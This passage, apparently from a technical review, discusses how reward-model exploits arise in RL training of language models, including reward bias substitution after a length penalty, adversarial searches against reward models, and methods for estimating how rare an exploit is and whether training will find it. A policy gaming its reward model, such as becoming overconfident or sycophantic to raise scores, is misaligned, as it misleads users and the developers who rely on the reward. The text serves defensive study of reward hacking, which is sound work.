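If training continues from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the reference model changes too. Wolf and colleagues found that policies trained this way began each round already far from the original model and had trouble recovering from earlier over-optimisation. Suppose an exploit had a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original model, π0, and the first round raised it to 10⁻³, still too rare for anyone to notice. A sample of 1,000 answers would have a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit if drawn from the original model, and a 63% chance if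 drawn from the new starting policy.

Loosening the search around the original model would include some of the text that later policies write, but also everything else equally far from that model. Repeating the strict search from the current policy takes about as much compute as the first search and covers the region where training will start.

Correcting one reward bias can also lead a policy to another exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the main target of TOMPA. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Raising λ to 8 cut the average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the policy's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice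 accuracy did not change. With λ = 0, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

The repair probably led to a large penalty for hedging. At λ = 8, an opening of about 11 tokens that admits uncertainty lowers the score by 0.88 points, and Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. A search before the repair could have correctly shown that training did not make the policy overconfident, but this would no longer have been true afterwards.

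A simplified case shows how one change can do this. Suppose that length and confidence vary under π0 according to a normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward is length + 0.5 × confidence. For the optimal KL-regularised policy, the average of each feature shifts by

(1/β) · [its own reward weight + ρ · the other feature's weight],

where ρ is the correlation between the two features under π0. The repair sets the reward weight of length to zero. The table gives the shifts at β = 1 for two reference models.

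| Reference model | Length before → after repair | Confidence before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident (ρ = −0.5) | +0.75 → −0.25 | 0 → +0.5 |
| Length and confidence are unrelated (ρ = 0) | +1 → 0 | +0.5 → +0.5 |

For the first reference model, longer answers tended to hedge, so the reward for length cancelled the reward for confidence. Removing the length reward leaves nothing to offset the confidence reward. For the second, the same repair removes the length bias without affecting confidence. A search that starts from a different reference model could therefore miss the new exploit, even if it attacks the repaired reward model.

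Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and true reward, and with identical scores on a fixed set of test responses. Only the reference model differs. In the first case the repair works. In the second it works but strengthens a different bias. In the third it replaces one bias with another, and quality stays the same or falls. In the fourth it removes something useful. No test on the fixed responses can distinguish these outcomes, even with access to the true reward. The researchers also surveyed 30 published repair studies and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out the unwanted outcomes.

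They recommend optimising against the repaired reward model, through best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two reference models. They would then measure the true reward and changes in other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. This detects a substitution only among the measured features. A fluent search on the repaired model could suggest more features to measure, if it starts from the policy the developers are about to train.

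## Can exploits be found freely and graded afterwards by their probability?

A developer can accept every exploit that an unrestricted search returns and then estimate how often π0 would write that kind of response. The developer would keep an odd-looking exploit that π0 writes once in 10,000 responses and discard a smoothly worded one that it writes once in 10³⁰. Most methods for estimating such small probabilities come from work on harmful outputs, but they apply to any kind of response that a program or a judge can recognise.

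### One string or a whole class?

Computing the probability of a single string takes only one pass of π0 over the finished response. But this is usually the wrong measure of how likely an exploit is, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable, even when the behavior it shows is fairly common. Wang and colleagues found uncited quotations from officials in about one in 60 of their sampled answers about made-up events, yet a single 200-token answer with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷.

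The useful quantity is the probability of the whole class,

p = Σ π0(y) · h(y),

where h(y) is 1 if the response y belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The function h can be another model's verdict. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, asked whether the code has bugs, ends its reply with "YES".

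An exploit's grade therefore depends on how broadly the developer defines the class of outputs it belongs to. The class of all incoherent answers that outscore GPT-5's is more probable than any one string from the TOMPA attack, but a single string gives little evidence of how much more probable.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had the same difficulty when studying requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Most of their experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass to compute but misses answers that give the same facts in a different order. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Prompts raise the same issue. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories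 of user queries that cause violations, because real users are unlikely to type the adversarial strings that prompt optimisation finds.

### Importance sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to sample from π0 and count. If p is 10⁻⁶, a million samples have a 37% chance of containing no example at all, and an estimate with an error of about 10% takes 100 million. Importance sampling draws from a different model instead, the proposal q, which writes the exploit often. It then corrects for the difference:

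p = E[h(y) · π0(y) / q(y)], with y drawn from q.

In practice the average is over n samples, each weighted by π0(y)/q(y). The weight is small when the proposal q produces y much more often than π0 does.

Suppose an exploit comes in two forms.

| Form of the exploit | Probability under π0 | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

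A typical batch of ten samples from the proposal contains three of form A, two of form B and five harmless responses, which count as zero. The estimate is (3 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ + 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁵)/10 = 10⁻⁴, which is correct. Ten samples from π0 would have a 0.1% chance of containing at least one exploit.

If there is also a form C, which π0 writes with probability 10⁻³ and the proposal writes with probability 10⁻⁵, the true total is 1.1 × 10⁻³. In 99% of attempts, 1,000 samples from the proposal contain no example of C, and the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴, 11 times too low. In the remaining 1%, C usually appears once with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1, roughly 90 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many attempts, but almost every attempt is wrong. Similarly, EleutherAI's early estimates of cheating were far too low because its openings missed unplanned cheating.

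Long responses make this worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. As a rule of thumb, importance sampling needs about e^K samples, where K is the KL divergence of π0's own exploits from the proposal. At 0.1 nats per token over 400 tokens, K is 40, which requires about 10¹⁷ samples. A free search tends to produce attackers far from π0, and these make poor proposals.

### From tiny models to multilevel splitting

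Wu and Hilton tested such estimates in 2024 on language models with one, two and four layers, small enough to check the results. They fed the models random tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The rare event was that the model's most likely next token was a particular target token. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose 256 targets per setting with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls, too few for most of the events to appear in plain sampling.

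Two of the methods used importance sampling, with proposals that favoured input tokens likely to produce the target. One of these adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-swapping search that Christian and colleagues ran against reward models. Another method recorded the model's activations on n random inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part to make n² artificial samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than a constant guess.

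Wu and Hilton point out that any attack can serve as a proposal for importance sampling if its sampling probabilities are computable, so in principle exploits can be found by a free search and graded afterwards. Their experiments differ from the reward-exploit setting in that the outputs were single tokens and the probabilities were over random inputs rather than a policy's sampled responses. Importance sampling also has to find examples of the event, and Wu and Hilton give a case where this fails. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, although anyone can work out how probable that hash is.

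Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same setting and found that the two approaches fail in opposite directions. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero. Recombination tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts of an activation need not be independent. Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which writes a rare event as a chain of likelier ones:

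P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Here s is a score and the levels L₁ to L_K rise towards the target. The algorithm keeps the samples that score above the current level, copies them, moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below that level, and then raises the level. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ is split into six steps, each with probability one in ten.

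When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. Recombination could score better under a measure that penalized underestimates heavily, because its estimates tended to be high. Wu and Hilton use such a measure, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer who mainly fears missing an exploit would want a similar measure.

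Splitting also works on large models that a researcher can only query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long responses only. They built their prompt distribution from a separate language model, and changing that model changed the estimates substantially. They therefore describe the results as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in deployment. An exploit's probability under some other reference model is likewise a poor estimate of its probability under π0.

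### Sampling exploits and measuring them together

A search can also produce exploits and their probability in one procedure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, sample from

σ(y) = π0(y) · φ(y) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · φ(y).

If φ(y) = exp(R(y)/β), this is the optimal KL-regularised attacker. If φ is h, the function that picks out one class of exploit, Z is the probability of that class. The procedure works on a set of partial responses.

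1. Each partial response grows by one token.
2. A "twist" function, a network trained for this purpose, estimates the average value of φ over the ways that π0 might finish each response.
3. The algorithm copies responses whose prospects have improved and drops those whose prospects have worsened.
4. At the last token, the true φ replaces the estimate. The average weights from all the steps, multiplied together, give an estimate of Z.

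The twist function supplies the average over possible endings that REFORM had to do without.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, searching for stories to which a classifier gave a probability above 99% of being toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Copying and dropping partial stories eventually gave accurate estimates of Z, and also using the twist function to guide the choice of each token reduced the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude. They checked the accuracy using a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The upper bound requires one exact sample from σ, which they got by sampling the model until it wrote a toxic story. A developer has no such sample for an exploit that π0 has never been seen to write.

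The same experiments suggest why a standard attacker can be a poor tool for estimating probabilities. In a task where the model had to fill in text before a given ending, the average KL divergence of the target from a PPO-trained model was 14.1 nats, compared with 4.9 for a model trained on exact samples. By the e^K rule, an estimate would need over a million samples from the PPO-trained model and about 130 from the other. PPO's objective allows a model to concentrate on some good answers and neglect others, like the proposal that hardly ever wrote form C. On the toxicity task the gap was small, with 1.3 nats for PPO and 1.1 for the twist method.

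### Estimates for full responses from larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the problem of grading exploits. It estimates how often a model's full response to a fixed prompt falls into a class that a judge recognises. To build the proposal distribution, the method adds a vector to the model's internal activations that makes the unwanted behaviour more common. It then brings the result back towards the original model, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. It uses the settings that bring the proposal closest to the original model's own unwanted responses.

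On 313 harmful requests and five models with up to 14 billion parameters, estimates from 1,000 samples of the proposal generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, two familiar reward exploits. In those tests, a response counted only if the judge found it coherent as well as sycophantic or false.

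Handing control back to the original model works well for exploits that rest on one rare decision. Suppose π0 makes that decision with probability 10⁻⁴ at a known point in a program. If a proposal makes it half the time and otherwise writes as π0 does, every exploit has the same importance weight, 2 × 10⁻⁴. A hundred samples then estimate the exploit's probability with a relative error of about 10%, while counting exploits in samples from π0 would take a million samples to do the same. A token search doesn't reduce the number of samples comparably unless the developer first turns its result into a model that writes varied examples of the same exploit.

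Each estimate applies to one wording of one prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the harmful requests, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude, and for one request it rose from an estimated 0.0 to 0.14. A developer therefore has to average over many training prompts.

### Lower bounds and the worst prompts

Sometimes it is enough to show that an exploit is at least a certain size. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the propensity bound, a measure of this kind. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that elicit such responses from open models like Llama and Qwen.

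A simple lower bound follows from the KL divergence. If an attacker q writes only responses of one class, then

p ≥ exp(−KL(q‖π0)),

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. An attacker that always writes an invented quotation and lies 14 nats from π0 proves that π0 writes such answers with a probability of at least 8 × 10⁻⁷. The bound averages logarithms instead of ratios, so a modest number of samples gives a steady figure. But it can be far too low. An attacker with a slightly different style, 0.3 nats per token over 400 tokens, gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵² even if π0 uses the trick every day. Such a bound can establish that training is likely to meet an exploit, but a tiny value is no reason to dismiss one.

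Jones and colleagues address a different gap, between the prompts a developer tests and the much larger number a model will see. For each prompt they compute the elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour. They take the ten highest values, transform them to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

Suppose the behaviour has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ on the top 1% of prompts and at least 10⁻⁴ on the top 0.1%. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The probability would then be at least about 0.2% on the top 0.01% of prompts and 1.7% on the top 0.001%. A test of 1,000 prompts would show nothing above roughly 10⁻⁴, but a test of 100,000 would probably include a prompt that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

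Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. Across their settings, the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal fit. They assume that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, which is easier to ensure when the later prompts come from a training set than when they come from the public.

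### From a probability to a training forecast

Consider a training run with 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 1,000 steps. It draws 64 × 8 × 1,000 = 512,000 responses. If an exploit has an average probability p across the prompts and the policy never changed, the expected number of appearances would be 512,000 · p, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)^512,000 ≈ 1 − exp(−512,000 · p).

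| Probability under π0 | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one | Chance within the first 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 | 99.4% | 40% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 40% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The last column matters because training needs time to amplify an exploit. One that first appears at step 950 will seldom become common by step 1,000.

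The calculation also shows that accuracy matters most at intermediate probabilities. A tenfold error hardly matters at 10⁻³, where training would almost certainly find the exploit either way, or at 10⁻⁹, where training would almost certainly miss it. But if the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the predicted chance that the exploit appears is 40%, while the actual chance is 99.4% if the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and 5% if it is 10⁻⁷.

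A developer may not need importance sampling to find exploits with a probability of 10⁻⁵ or more. Drawing 512,000 responses from π0 and judging the highest-scoring ones takes less compute than the training run, because it requires no updates, and it can reveal exploits that nobody had thought to name.

### Why the forecast can be too low or too high

The table treats the policy as fixed, but training can reach an exploit in stages if partial versions also raise the reward. Suppose an exploit needs three unusual features, each with an independent probability of 10⁻³. All three appear together with probability 10⁻⁹, so the table gives a 0.05% chance of ever seeing the full exploit. But a single feature appears about once every two steps, and if it raises the reward by itself, training can make it common. Once half of all responses have it, a response that also has a second feature has a probability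 of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and appears about once every four steps. Training can reach the third feature in the same way.

Multilevel splitting also breaks a rare event into steps, but it is only an analogy for reinforcement learning. Splitting keeps whatever scores above the current level, while reinforcement learning has to learn and generalise from the few examples it samples. Neither Parulekar and Liu nor Eshra and colleagues trained a policy to see whether it passes through the same stages. A developer could still score partial versions of each exploit with the reward model, and treat the forecast as too low wherever those versions score higher than ordinary answers.

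A single appearance may also be too little for the policy to learn the exploit, which makes the forecast too high. In GRPO, if one response in a group of eight scores above seven equal ones, its advantage is 2.6 no matter how much higher it scores. Suppose the resulting update doubles the exploit's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The next appearance is then still about 1,000 steps away on average, which is the length of the whole run.

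### Grading cannot restore what the search never found

Filtering exploits by estimated probability removes those too rare to matter, which improves precision but not recall. Jones and colleagues note that searching by optimisation can find behaviours too rare ever to occur, and can miss others because it attacks in the wrong place or stops at a local optimum.

An unrestricted search is especially likely to miss the exploits a policy is most likely to produce. If gibberish scores +40 and a fluent exploit +5, the search will return gibberish every time it succeeds. Grading by probability then rejects all of these results, and the developer still hasn't seen the fluent exploit. Running the search longer only produces more gibberish. To find the fluent exploit, the search has to penalize improbable text while it runs, which makes it a restricted search again.
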